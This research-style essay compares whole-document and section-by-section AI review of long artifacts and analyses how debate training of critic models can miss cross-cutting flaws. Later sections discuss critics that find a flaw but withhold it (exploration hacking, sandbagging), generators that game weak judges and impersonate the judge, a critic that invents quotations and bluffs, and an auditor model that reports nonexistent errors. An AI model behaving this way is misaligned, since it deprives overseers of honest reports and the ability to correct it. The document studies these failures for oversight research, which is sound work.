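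Reviewers sometimes invent the flaws they report. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir" in academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them, eight papers at a time. It found only 4 of 144 and reported others that didn't exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". The model had to fetch the papers from web links, so it may never have read some of them. A debate that accepts only genuine quotations would reject an invented phrase like this one.

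It would not reject a mistaken complaint attached to a genuine quotation. In another of these tests, Gemini reported six errors in one paper, none of which Parekh and colleagues had planted. They didn't determine whether the six were real mistakes in the original paper. Litvak's best system made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and caught 71 planted errors. Nobody has checked how many of its other comments were correct, either.

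## Whole-document reading compared with passage-by-passage review

How a review divides up the reading can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model, found 55.8% of the errors planted in research papers when it checked each paper passage by passage. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, found 54.3% when it read each paper in one go.

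The test used 24 papers from eight fields, from genomics to computational complexity. The researchers planted wrong signs and numbers in equations, false claims, broken steps in proofs, and mistakes in the design or interpretation of experiments. They then compared three designs:

- In one pass, a single prompt gives the model the whole paper and asks for every problem.
- In a sweep, a program called OpenAIReview splits the paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters, and the model checks them in order. Alongside each passage, it sees the five before it, the two after it and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far.
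- With section reviewers and an editor, a program called 'coarse sends the sections to separate reviewers working in parallel. It adds a reviewer for the paper as a whole, and an editor merges and filters the comments.

| Model | One pass | Sweep | Section reviewers and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% | not run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% | 20.7% |
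| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% | 12.3% |

The sweep did better than one pass for all six models overall, but not in every field. On the three mathematics papers, GPT-5.5 found 79.3% of the errors in one pass and 62.1% in the sweep, which is consistent with 23 and 18 errors out of 29.

Across all the papers, the sweep raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 67.0% to 83.3% for false claims and from 67.0% to 85.2% for experimental mistakes. It barely raised the rate for equation errors, from 45.8% to 47.3%. For broken reasoning, the paper's introduction reports a rise from 36.8% to 68.4% without naming the model, while the detailed results for GPT-5.5 show a rise from 60% to 70%. The test contained few reasoning errors because the researchers planted them only in proofs.

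They suggest that the running summary explains the pattern, because a wrong sign is often visible within one equation, while a false claim may conflict with something pages away. But they kept only equation errors that conflicted with the surrounding text or another passage, so their four kinds of error don't separate local flaws from ones that span passages. They also don't report how detection changed with the distance between conflicting passages.

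### What else differed between the designs

The sweep used far more computation. On a separate set of 74 conference papers, the researchers spent $177 on sweeps and $27 on single passes with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran the models without a reasoning mode, so in a single pass a model had to go straight from reading a paper to listing its faults. Models also listed fewer faults in a single pass. On the weaker conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 7 comments in one pass and 22 in the sweep.

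One sweep cost as much as six single-pass readings of each paper. The researchers didn't test pooling the lists from six such readings, and the result is hard to predict because extra runs added nothing in Litvak's test but a good deal in Song's.

The sweep was also closer to whole-document reading than its name suggests. The passage under review and its seven neighbours total about 64,000 characters, or roughly 10,000 words. A paper of that length has eight passages, so when the model checks the sixth, its input includes the entire paper.

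In the hospital plan, 64,000 characters would cover only about 21 of the 300 sections. Sections 12 and 241 would never appear together, so only the running summary could connect them. OpenAIReview allows the summary to grow to a tenth of the document's length, which is about 15,000 words for the plan. The summary would have to keep the fact that the hospital relies on generator B during the changeover weekend through more than 80 updates, all made before the model has read why that fact matters.

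In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) show how such facts get lost. They had models write novels one chapter at a time, with a summary of the story so far in place of the earlier text. In one novel, Dr Vale says in chapter 13 that she was born in 1961. The summary later gave the year as "approximately 1963", and chapter 38 gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long by then, so it had room for the right year.

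A reviewer's summary may hold up better, because OpenAIReview instructs the model to preserve existing entries, while the novelist's summary was rewritten after every chapter. Wan and Chen's writing program keeps a structured list of facts, and it preserved dates better. But it could also store a mistake. In one story, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane in chapter 4, the program recorded the new name, and the later chapters used it. A reviewer who compared those chapters only with the record would have found no conflict.

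The low rates for the section reviewers are even harder to interpret. The researchers think the editor is largely responsible, because 'coarse reports only the five to ten most important problems in a paper. But that may not be the whole explanation, since on ordinary conference papers 'coarse running on DeepSeek made about 18 comments per paper, more than the sweep did with the same model. The section reviewers may have missed errors because they worked separately, or the editor may have discarded errors they had found. Finding out would require testing a version without the editor.

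Fukui's split-document experiment, in which detection fell from 87.5% to 15.0%, is much better evidence about isolation, because he used the same model throughout.

### One window, checked against everything before it

Wan and Chen also needed a way to count contradictions in novels of different lengths. They first asked an AI judge to list the contradictions in whole novels, which an early version of their writing program had generated from 20 story ideas.

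| Length of novel | Contradictions reported per novel | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.9 |

The longest novels were five times as long as the shortest, but the judge reported only two and a half times as many contradictions in them. Wan and Chen thought the judge probably couldn't list every contradiction in so long a text, although the long novels may instead have had fewer per word. They therefore gave the judge less to report on.

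The new design places a marker in the novel about 10,000 words before the end. The judge still reads the whole novel, but it reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The earlier passage can be anywhere. The judge reads the novel five times, looking for a different category of error each time, such as mistakes about characters or the timeline.

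In novels that DeepSeek wrote with the finished program, the judge using this design reported between 6 and 9 contradictions per 10,000 words at every length. The rate no longer fell steeply with length, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the program and the instructions had both changed.

Next, the researchers tested whether the judge could still find a contradiction when the first statement came much earlier in the text than the second. They planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, 30 at each of four text lengths from 10,000 to 100,000 words. They always put the second statement inside the final window, and put the first just before the window, halfway back or in the opening chapter. Each pair carried a unique marker so that they could search for it in the judge's reports.

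The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported all 120 pairs and put 119 of them in the right category. In the longest novels, some of the paired statements were about 101,000 words apart. In an earlier trial with a weaker judge, detection fell from 93% in the shorter novels to 53% in the longer ones.

Wan and Chen describe these contradictions as explicit and conspicuous, and say that the perfect score is not evidence about subtle ones. The judge also raised many false alarms. Of 24 planted pairs that contained no contradiction, it reported 6 as the kind of contradiction under test. It reported some kind of error in 19 of the 24, mostly because the inserted text didn't match the style of the story.

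The test also did not include a judge looking for the same 120 pairs by reading whole novels without a window. Such a judge might have found them all too. The test does show that a strong model can notice a conflict between two passages that are far apart in the text when it has both in front of it.

A smaller comparison suggests that what the judge is asked to check matters as well as the text it reads. Wan and Chen ran the judge twice on the same 20 stories of about 10,000 words, once with every chapter marked for checking and once with no marker. Marking the chapters raised the share of confirmed problems that the judge found from about 38% to 91%, with about the same share of false alarms. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because even in the unmarked version the instructions told the judge to report only what came after a marker.

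### How far apart natural contradictions are

When researchers plant a contradiction, they choose how far apart its two passages are. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance, as a share of the story's length, for contradictions that models made by accident while writing stories. The average distance was 31.0% for contradictions about geography and 29.7% for those about dates and times. Four other types averaged between 23% and 26%. Only unintended changes in the narrator's point of view were usually close together, at 4.7%.

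If thirty reviewers divide a story equally, each gets 3.3% of it. All seven average distances between the two halves of a contradiction are larger than that, so a reviewer who reads only one piece would rarely see both halves. These distances come only from contradictions that the researchers' AI checker found, and it may have missed distant ones more often.

Li and colleagues tested the checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It looked for five categories of error separately, as Wan and Chen's judge did, and found 55.0% of the errors. Two professional web novelists read the same stories in full and found only 17.1%, but they were paid a dollar per story and finished all 200 in two days. Even if they split the stories between them and worked eight-hour days, they had less than ten minutes per story, so lack of time probably limited how many errors they found.

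### Code reviewers that can look elsewhere

Code review allows a more direct comparison between reviewers who can see only part of a work and those who can see the rest. When a programmer proposes a change to a few files in a large project, a reviewer can read only the changed lines or look at other files too.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,505 confirmed problems in 200 proposed changes. Experienced engineers recorded how much a reviewer would need to see to notice each problem. The changed lines were enough for 754 problems, another 518 required the rest of the same file, and 233 required something from outside it. The researchers then tested reviewers that saw only the change, reviewers that also received three retrieved pieces of code, and agents that could look up anything.

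| Model | Only the change: problems visible in it | Only the change: problems needing outside information | With retrieved code: problems needing outside information | Agent: problems needing outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 42.9% | 40.3% | 3.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8% | 38.6% | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 36.9% | 34.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 33.8% | 17.6% | 19.3% | 5.9% |
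| GLM-4.7 | 31.4% | 21.0% | 19.3% | 4.4% |

Even reviewers who saw only the change found up to 43% of the problems classed as needing outside information. This is partly because the category includes problems a reviewer could notice from the programmer's description of the change, which every reviewer received. A model may also guess correctly that a change will break something elsewhere. The 233 problems are therefore a loose measure of cross-cutting flaws.

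The retrieved code hardly helped. The program chose the three pieces because their wording resembled the change. A second method, which chose code by similarity of meaning, did no better overall. In the hospital plan, a search for text resembling section 241 would probably return other maintenance schedules rather than section 12.

The agents made very few comments, so their low rates don't show that looking things up is harmful. As an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about one comment for every 19 it made when it saw only the change, but 40% of its comments as an agent matched a confirmed problem, compared with 9% of the others. Four of the five models did slightly better as agents on problems needing outside information than on those visible in the change. Without lookups, all five did worse on the problems needing outside information. This suggests that the agents used what they looked up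 but reported too few of the problems visible in the change.

The list of problems has its own bias. AI reviewers first raised 1,114 of the 1,505 problems, and all five tested models were among those used as reviewers.

Retrieved code helped more in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026). In one of its examples, a programmer adds a function that deletes a test resource through an old version of an interface. Another file changed in the same task creates that resource through the new version. An LLM reviewer that saw only the added function suggested checking whether the resource exists before deleting it. When it also saw the other file, it pointed out that the function used the old version, as the human reviewer had.

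Sun and colleagues tested 1,438 cases. They counted a case as a success when at least one comment led a code-editing model to make exactly the change that the programmer eventually made. The test is demanding, and even human reviewers' comments passed it only 36.1% of the time.

| Instructions and context | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Report the most important problem, seeing only the change | 17.2% |
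| List every problem, seeing only the change | 21.8% |
| List every problem, with the surrounding function and similar code from related files | 25.6% |
| Combine the lists made with and without the extra code | 28.0% |

Asking for a full list helped slightly more than adding code did. Like the reviewer in the first row, a debate critic allowed only one short objection may notice the right problem but report another. Extra material can also distract, since reviewers that saw only the change raised some useful points that reviewers given more material missed (last row). Combining the lists raised the number of comments per case to 7.2, compared with 3.1 for reviewers without extra code, but the researchers could cut the combined list back to 3.1 and keep nearly all of the benefit.

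*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that divides the work in a fixed way, assigning a separate reviewer to each changed file, but lets each reviewer search the project and read other files. A filter then removes comments that the changed lines directly contradict. Li, Zhuang and colleagues tested the program on *AACR-Bench*, which several of them had helped to build. They measured performance with an F1 score, which is high only when a reviewer finds many of the problems and raises few false alarms. With Claude Opus 4.6, the program scored 25.1%, while the same model scored 11.6% in Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. Across the models they tried, the program also used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens, the units in which models process text.

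Both reviewers could look at other files, so access alone can't explain the difference. The fixed assignments may have helped by giving each changed file a reader. But the search tools and the final filter also differed, and an F1 score doesn't show whether the extra problems were cross-cutting.

### The price of giving every reviewer the whole plan

Chunk-by-chunk review assigns every piece of the artifact to a reviewer and hides the other pieces from that reviewer, but a reviewer can be assigned one piece and still see the rest. Fukui's result shows how much worse reviews can get when the other pieces are hidden, while the sweeps and *OpenCodeReview* suggest that assigning every piece is still worthwhile. It is therefore more useful to compare reviewers who can see the rest of the artifact with reviewers who can't.

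A fixed sweep with full context keeps the reviewers' assignments but gives each reviewer the whole artifact. In the hospital plan, the second reviewer would still be responsible for sections 11 to 20 and the twenty-fifth for sections 241 to 250. But each could read all 300 sections and would look for anything that conflicts with its own ten.

The cost in reading is the number of reviewers multiplied by the length of the artifact:

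| Design for the 150,000-word plan | Readings | Total words read | Pairs of sections seen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 150,000 | all 44,850 |
| Thirty reviewers, ten sections each | 30 | 150,000 | 1,350 |
| Thirty reviewers, each with everything up to the end of its block | 30 | 2.3 million | all 44,850 |
| Thirty reviewers, each with the whole plan | 30 | 4.5 million | all 44,850 |
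| Every pair of sections separately | 44,850 | 45 million | all 44,850 |

The third design moves Wan and Chen's window through the whole plan. It takes half as much work as the fourth and still covers every pair of sections, because whoever checks the later section of a pair can see the earlier one. Wan and Chen tested only the final window of each longer novel, so we can only guess how well the method would perform over a whole document.

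If the plan doubles in length and the blocks stay the same size, twice as many reviewers each read twice as much, so the total reading quadruples. It grows at the same rate as the work of comparing every pair, but starts much lower.

For a plan of this size, the cost is small. The fourth design requires reading about 6 million tokens, which would cost about $1.30 at the off-peak price that Wan and Chen paid for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, or $6.60 with a separate reading for each of five categories of error. Providers charge much less for rereading text that a model has just processed, if each request begins with the same text. Putting the plan first and the assignment last would therefore reduce the cost of the five-category sweep to about 25 cents, plus the cost of writing the comments. A stronger model would cost more, and a large codebase might not fit into a model's input, in which case the reviewers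 would have to look things up.

A reviewer can have two sections in view without comparing them. The clash over generator B should be fairly easy to find in a full-context sweep, because the reviewer of section 241 only has to ask what else happens to generator B that weekend. The lift problem is harder to find, because the reviewer of section 150 still has to think of the lifts.

Some flaws don't belong to any single block. No reviewer is responsible for the blood bank if the plan never mentions it. Wan and Chen had the same problem with plot threads that a novel opens and never closes. No later passage contradicts the opening, so they had the judge look for these threads across the whole novel instead of within the window. Reviewers can also miss small demands that add up across blocks. If forty sections each book the same two porters for an hour on the Saturday, every booking looks reasonable,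 and someone has to total them to see that each porter is booked for forty hours that day.

Broad judgements about an artifact may also need a separate reader. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, people wrote 39% of all comments on a set of conference papers but 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as complaints that its idea wasn't new. On average, they raised nine such concerns per paper that none of the AI systems mentioned.

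Thirty copies of one model will also share many blind spots, and each could find a false conflict in any of 290 other sections. If they raise false alarms as readily as Wan and Chen's judge did, someone will have to sort through a long list of reported conflicts.

A critic in a debate could do that sorting by running the sweep first, checking each reported conflict against the plan, and taking the most serious one to the judge, who would read only the two sections involved. If the critic reported no flaw, that would be stronger evidence that the plan has none than if the critic had stopped at section 88, because a reader with the whole plan available would have read every section.

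Nobody has shown that combining debate with passage-by-passage review would work better than either alone. None of the debate experiments includes a passage-by-passage review of the same artifacts, and none of these comparisons of review designs includes a debate. A fair test would give each method the same model, the same planted flaws and the same amount of compute. It would also count both what the critic found and what it told the judge, since a passage-by-passage review can list fifty problems and a debater may have room for only one.

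## Training debaters to search: when the right comparison is never tried

The rules of debate don't require a critic to search the whole plan or compare distant sections. The critic has to learn to do this in training, but if it never compares section 12 with section 241, it never earns the reward for doing so.

In a common form of this training, the model writes several critiques of the same plan, and the training program scores each against the others. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant is

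advantage = (reward for this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight critiques of a plan receive zero reward, every advantage is zero, and the critic learns nothing from that plan.

Partial votes can make this worse. Suppose two of the eight critiques complain about the paragraph order in section 88 and each win one vote in eight, while the other six win none. Each complaint then has an advantage of 1.7. If one critique had exposed the power cut and won every vote while the other seven won none, its advantage would have been 2.6. Because the formula measures rewards against the spread within the group, a trivial complaint can get about two-thirds of the advantage of the decisive objection when no critique finds the real flaw.

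### One chance in 44,850

Suppose every training plan has 300 sections, exactly one pair of which clash, and the critic quotes two sections at random in each debate. It has a 1 in 44,850 chance of quoting the right two. Over 30,000 training debates, it would quote them 30,000 / 44,850 = 0.67 times on average. The chance that a training run never contains the comparison it is supposed to reward is (1 − 1/44,850)^30,000, or about 51%. If the critic had to quote three particular sections together to show the flaw, and picked three at random, that chance would be more than 99%.

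Training runs in which the critic happened to quote the right two sections would gain very little. One success in 30,000 debates makes one small adjustment to the model, and in the next plan two other sections clash. The critic needs to learn a habit, such as tracing each machine through the plan, and it doesn't learn that from quoting the right pair once by luck.

Real models do much better than this because they don't choose sections at random. Their training data includes a lot of text about maintenance and backup power, so a model checking the changeover weekend may well search the plan for "generator B". If it makes the right comparison in 1% of debates, 30,000 debates contain about 300 successes, which is enough to learn from.

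That head start shrinks when the two sections share no name, as with the lifts and the list of circuits, or when the flaw is an omission and the text gives no hint of it. Easy wins can also reduce it. A critic that wins 40% of its debates with local flaws and 1% with cross-cutting ones is rewarded forty times as often for reading sections one at a time as for comparing them. It may then compare sections less and less until it stops doing so in training.

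### More frequent successes or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing successes more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that, when given 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original models produced correct answers to the problems that the trained models could solve.

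Later results on small models support the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. A fall like that would matter for a critic that makes its best move only occasionally.

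There are clear counterexamples. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave their model puzzles in an invented programming language, which it failed to solve in 128 attempts. After two stages of training, it solved all the test puzzles of that type. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small artificial setting in which a model rewarded only for correct final answers learned to solve problems that it had rarely solved before training, even when given far more attempts.

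The evidence is also mixed on the more specific problem of a critic that can read both sections but never combines them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. But Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied a model that could solve single arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. It didn't improve at all when they trained it on chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next. When its earlier training had included some two-problem chains, the same training on longer chains improved it substantially.

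They point out the conflict with Yuan and colleagues and suggest that the answer depends on the setting. It is safer to assume that a critic needs some examples of comparing distant sections before reinforcement learning can build on them. The critic's task is also harder in one respect, because the arithmetic problems specified which parts to combine, while nothing in the hospital plan links section 12 to section 241.

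### What an unfound flaw does to the generator

The model that generates the plan learns from whatever the critic finds. Suppose generator B's annual service is due on the changeover weekend. One version of the plan schedules the service for that weekend, which cuts off the power. Another postpones it by two weeks, which keeps the power on but leaves the generator overdue.

A critic that reads sections one at a time has no objection to the dangerous plan. Against the safe plan, it can quote the overdue service and perhaps win two votes in eight. The generator earns 1 for the dangerous plan and 0.75 for the safe one, so training favours the dangerous plan. If both plans looked equally good section by section, training would still not favour the safe one.

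This argument rests on the reward rules. The debate-training studies so far haven't measured whether cross-cutting flaws become more common during training. Kenton and colleagues provide indirect support from runs that trained a generator on a judge's verdicts with no critic. The generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to exploit mistakes the judge didn't catch. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the missing critic. A generator could exploit a critic's blind spots in the same way, although it would first have to stumble on them too.

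The critic won't necessarily learn to search further once the generator stops making local mistakes. If all its critiques then fail, the advantages are all zero, and it has nothing to learn from. If a few trivial complaints still win a vote, it learns to make more of those.

### Debate training on mathematics

The best evidence on what debate training achieves comes from the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model for matching them.

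| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. It raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy stayed near that peak, whereas without a critic it fell as training continued. That would help with a hospital plan, because nobody would have an answer key to show when to stop training.

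Accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To see who was still learning, Kenton and colleagues played each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic seemed to stop improving after roughly the first quarter of training, and the generator after about 40%. Pfau (2025) explained in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that theorems about debate describe its equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and that researchers need separate evidence that training has reached it. A flat curve isn't enough, because a critic can also stop improving when it has run out of moves to try, even if it hasn't found the best one.

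Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train a critic against a fixed generator. It learned to tell fairly well whether a solution was right, so failure to recognise errors was probably not the main limit in this study. When they instead rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change.

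The 150-word limit stops the critic from winning by length, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. An explanation of a conflict that runs through five sections, for example, may not fit.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, saw another kind of bad critique in similar experiments. Their critic learned to denounce every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers, though the generator's accuracy still rose. Critics probably learn this kind of move early in training because it works on many problems. A harsh tone might win votes against any plan, while quoting sections 12 and 241 wins only against this one. Kenton and colleagues similarly point out that generators learned to exploit the judge more easily than they learned mathematics, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next.

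The two studies show that training changes what a critic does, for better and worse. By the end of training, the critic in the August study was pointing out steps that the generator had skipped, but also quibbling over the wording of problems. However, a competition solution is short enough to read in full, and the judge ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could solve the problem itself and compare answers. That takes mathematical ability, but it doesn't require choosing which of 44,850 pairs to compare, so the study can't show whether debate training would teach a model to make that choice.

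Training studies with longer texts don't settle this either. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on the same reading test that Michael and colleagues had used with people, and judges became more accurate. The debaters had a question and an assigned answer, so they knew what to look for. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model in prover-estimator debate on the same test. The models settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator (the debater that gives the probabilities), or they stopped giving useful information. Guan and Hou think the model's size doesn't fully explain the problem, but they didn't test a larger one. Their result is still a warning that training may never reach a game's equilibrium, even if honesty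 is rewarded there.

### Training on planted flaws

A trainer can get the debater to try the right comparison more often by supplying plans with known conflicts, starting with easy ones. In an early plan, the two conflicting sections might be next to each other and both name generator B. Later plans could move the sections apart, use different names for the generator or spread the conflict over three sections.

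Results from other tasks make this look promising. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems joined in pairs solved 69.4% of problems joined in threes, compared with 40.3% when trained on single problems. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), an agent was trained on machine-learning projects with up to ten planted bugs. In one example with ten bugs, the untrained model kept rewriting the main file and fixed none, while the trained agent repaired seven in a single turn, working across eight files, and then found the other three. The agent knew to keep looking because it could run the code and see that the score was still too low, but a debater checking a hospital plan would have no such signal until the changeover weekend.

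This kind of training leaves out flaws that are too hard. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes one agent that plants bugs for another to fix. The first agent gets the most reward when the second succeeds occasionally but rarely, which keeps the exercises useful. It gets less reward for a bug that is never fixed, even if that bug resembles the flaws that matter most.

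Cai and colleagues dealt with unsolved problems by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that their models rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, chose 20 near that limit, and trained the models on worked solutions before returning to reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the method needs a teacher that can write the worked solutions, so it can't help with a flaw that no available teacher can find.

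Planted flaws can also teach a critic the wrong lesson. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) shows machine-made errors that were too simple, such as a worked maths solution that used the wrong price range. Other planted flaws are awkwardly written. About a third of the contradictions from Teo and colleagues, for example, fitted badly with the neighbouring sentences. Awkward wording does more harm in training than in a test, because the critic earns rewards for spotting it and may never learn to compare sections. Harmless edits elsewhere in the plan would help, since an awkward sentence would then no longer give the flaw away.

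### Rewarding half of a find

*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) proves why rewarding only the final answer teaches a model so little about finding evidence. When an answer depends on several passages, the learning signal for choosing one of them is weaker when the model is less likely to have chosen the others already. If a critic quotes section 12 and picks a second section at random, its chance of picking the right one is 1 in 299. If it needs two more sections to show the flaw, the chance of picking both is 1 in 44,551.

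They therefore gave the model some reward for each needed passage it selected. If quoting section 12 earned a tenth of the full reward by itself, the signal for quoting it would be about 30 times as strong as with an all-or-nothing reward.

They tested this with 46,000 questions about long documents, using another model's record of the passages needed to answer each question. Under the ordinary reward, the models soon stopped getting better at selecting those passages. On a test that required combining facts from long texts, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% before training, 73.2% after training with the ordinary reward, and 88.9% after training with the extra reward.

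A critic could earn such a reward by quoting everything, so Chen, Shieh and Bing also penalized the model for irrelevant passages. They found that rewarding evidence alone brought quick gains that later faded, because nothing pushed the model to use the evidence correctly. Sun, Cao and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded programs for each test passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding complete solutions, and the model failed almost completely for about 450 steps before its success rate rose suddenly to almost 100%, so a trainer who stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that the method didn't work.

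In a debate, the judge can't give a critic partial credit for finding only one of two conflicting sections. Section 12 is sound on its own, so a critic that quotes only that section hasn't shown a flaw. Only someone who already knows about section 241 can tell that the critic has found half of the problem, which limits partial credit to artifacts whose flaws the trainer knows.

### Giving the critic more computing power

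More attempts help even without labels. If the critic writes eight critiques of each plan instead of one, it makes 240,000 blind guesses over 30,000 plans. The chance that none succeeds falls to 0.5%, but the expected number of successes is about five, which is still very few to learn from.

Running a full-context sweep before each critique would help more, because the critic would no longer depend on luck to see the two sections together with an instruction to compare them. At the $1.30 per sweep estimated earlier for a cheap model, 30,000 sweeps would cost about $39,000, or about $312,000 if each of eight critiques needed its own sweep. A large laboratory could afford that, although stronger models cost more.

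It is less clear how much a critic gains from training alongside the generator. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that fixed critics did no better than having no critic. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that improving the generator against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both sides. But instead of training the models, they sampled many responses and kept the best, which can only select moves that a model already makes. Wells and colleagues point out that training can gradually reach moves that were almost absent at first, and a new way of searching might be one of them.

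A critic may use extra computing power to persuade the judge rather than to search for flaws. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, the critic learned to invent quotations and bluff. Even if the debate allows only genuine quotations, a stronger critic could use its advantage to make a trivial complaint sound serious.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways to check whether a debater has missed rewards it could have earned, mainly to catch deliberate avoidance. One is to sample many responses from a trusted model and see how much better the best one does. The other is to freeze the generator and keep training the critic against it. If the generator's reward drops, the critic had been missing something. If the reward holds steady, the plan may be sound, or the critic may have spent the extra training checking sections one at a time, as it did before.

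## Debaters that find the flaw and do not report it

Suppose the critic reads sections 12 and 241 and finds that generator B will be out of service during the changeover, but objects only to the paragraph order in section 88. More computing time or practice at comparing distant sections won't help, because the critic has already found the conflict between the two sections.

Buhl and colleagues deal with this possibility in their safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, and the argument has four steps:

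1. Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium.
2. At that equilibrium, the agent answers honestly in nearly all cases.
3. Further training while the agent is in use keeps its error rate low.
4. The agent works in a setting where a few errors can't cause a disaster.

The first step fails if the critic withholds the clash. Its reward may have levelled off, but it could get more by mentioning generator B, so the debaters haven't reached the equilibrium that the second step relies on. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up substantial reward. They don't yet know how to get this evidence, and they call this a major gap. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle at this point in the argument, but admit that this is mostly a hunch.

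A big attraction of an exploration guarantee is that nobody has to work out the critic's goals, only whether it could have earned more reward. Even with a guarantee, though, the hospital plan fits the fourth step badly, because an error rate of 1% allows ten bad plans in a thousand, and any one of them could cut off a hospital's power. Buhl and colleagues say that their argument doesn't cover settings where a single error can do great harm.

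### Why silence should lose

If the judge recognises the clash, the critic earns a reward of 1 for quoting the two sections, 0.125 for complaining about the paragraph order and 0 for staying silent. Any reward it gives up goes to its opponent, so a critic that maximised only its own reward would always report the clash.

Training should also discourage a critic with some other goal from withholding flaws, unless it withholds them very consistently. Suppose it reports the clash in 1% of its critiques. Over 100 such plans, with eight critiques of each, it would report the clash about eight times. Each of those critiques would earn a much higher reward than the others of the same plan, so training would make reporting more likely. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025) makes this argument about reinforcement learning in general.

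The mathematics runs by Kenton and colleagues offer some support. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because conceding earned it no reward. In other runs they told the generator to give wrong answers, and with training it still reached about its usual peak accuracy. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model may drop an instruction more easily than a goal it has learned. The results also show only that training discourages silence in general. A critic could learn to raise many objections and still leave out one particular kind of flaw.

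### When silence costs little

The penalty for silence depends on the judge. Suppose a weaker judge casts only three of its eight votes against the plan after seeing both sections, and two after reading about the paragraph order instead. The critic then loses 0.125 by withholding the clash, rather than 0.875. Chance variation in eight votes can easily hide a difference that small, so training needs many more debates to detect it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) concludes that noise in the judge's feedback can disproportionately damage what debaters learn.

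In a 2026 experiment with small models on question-answering tasks, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that training removed sandbagging more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer.

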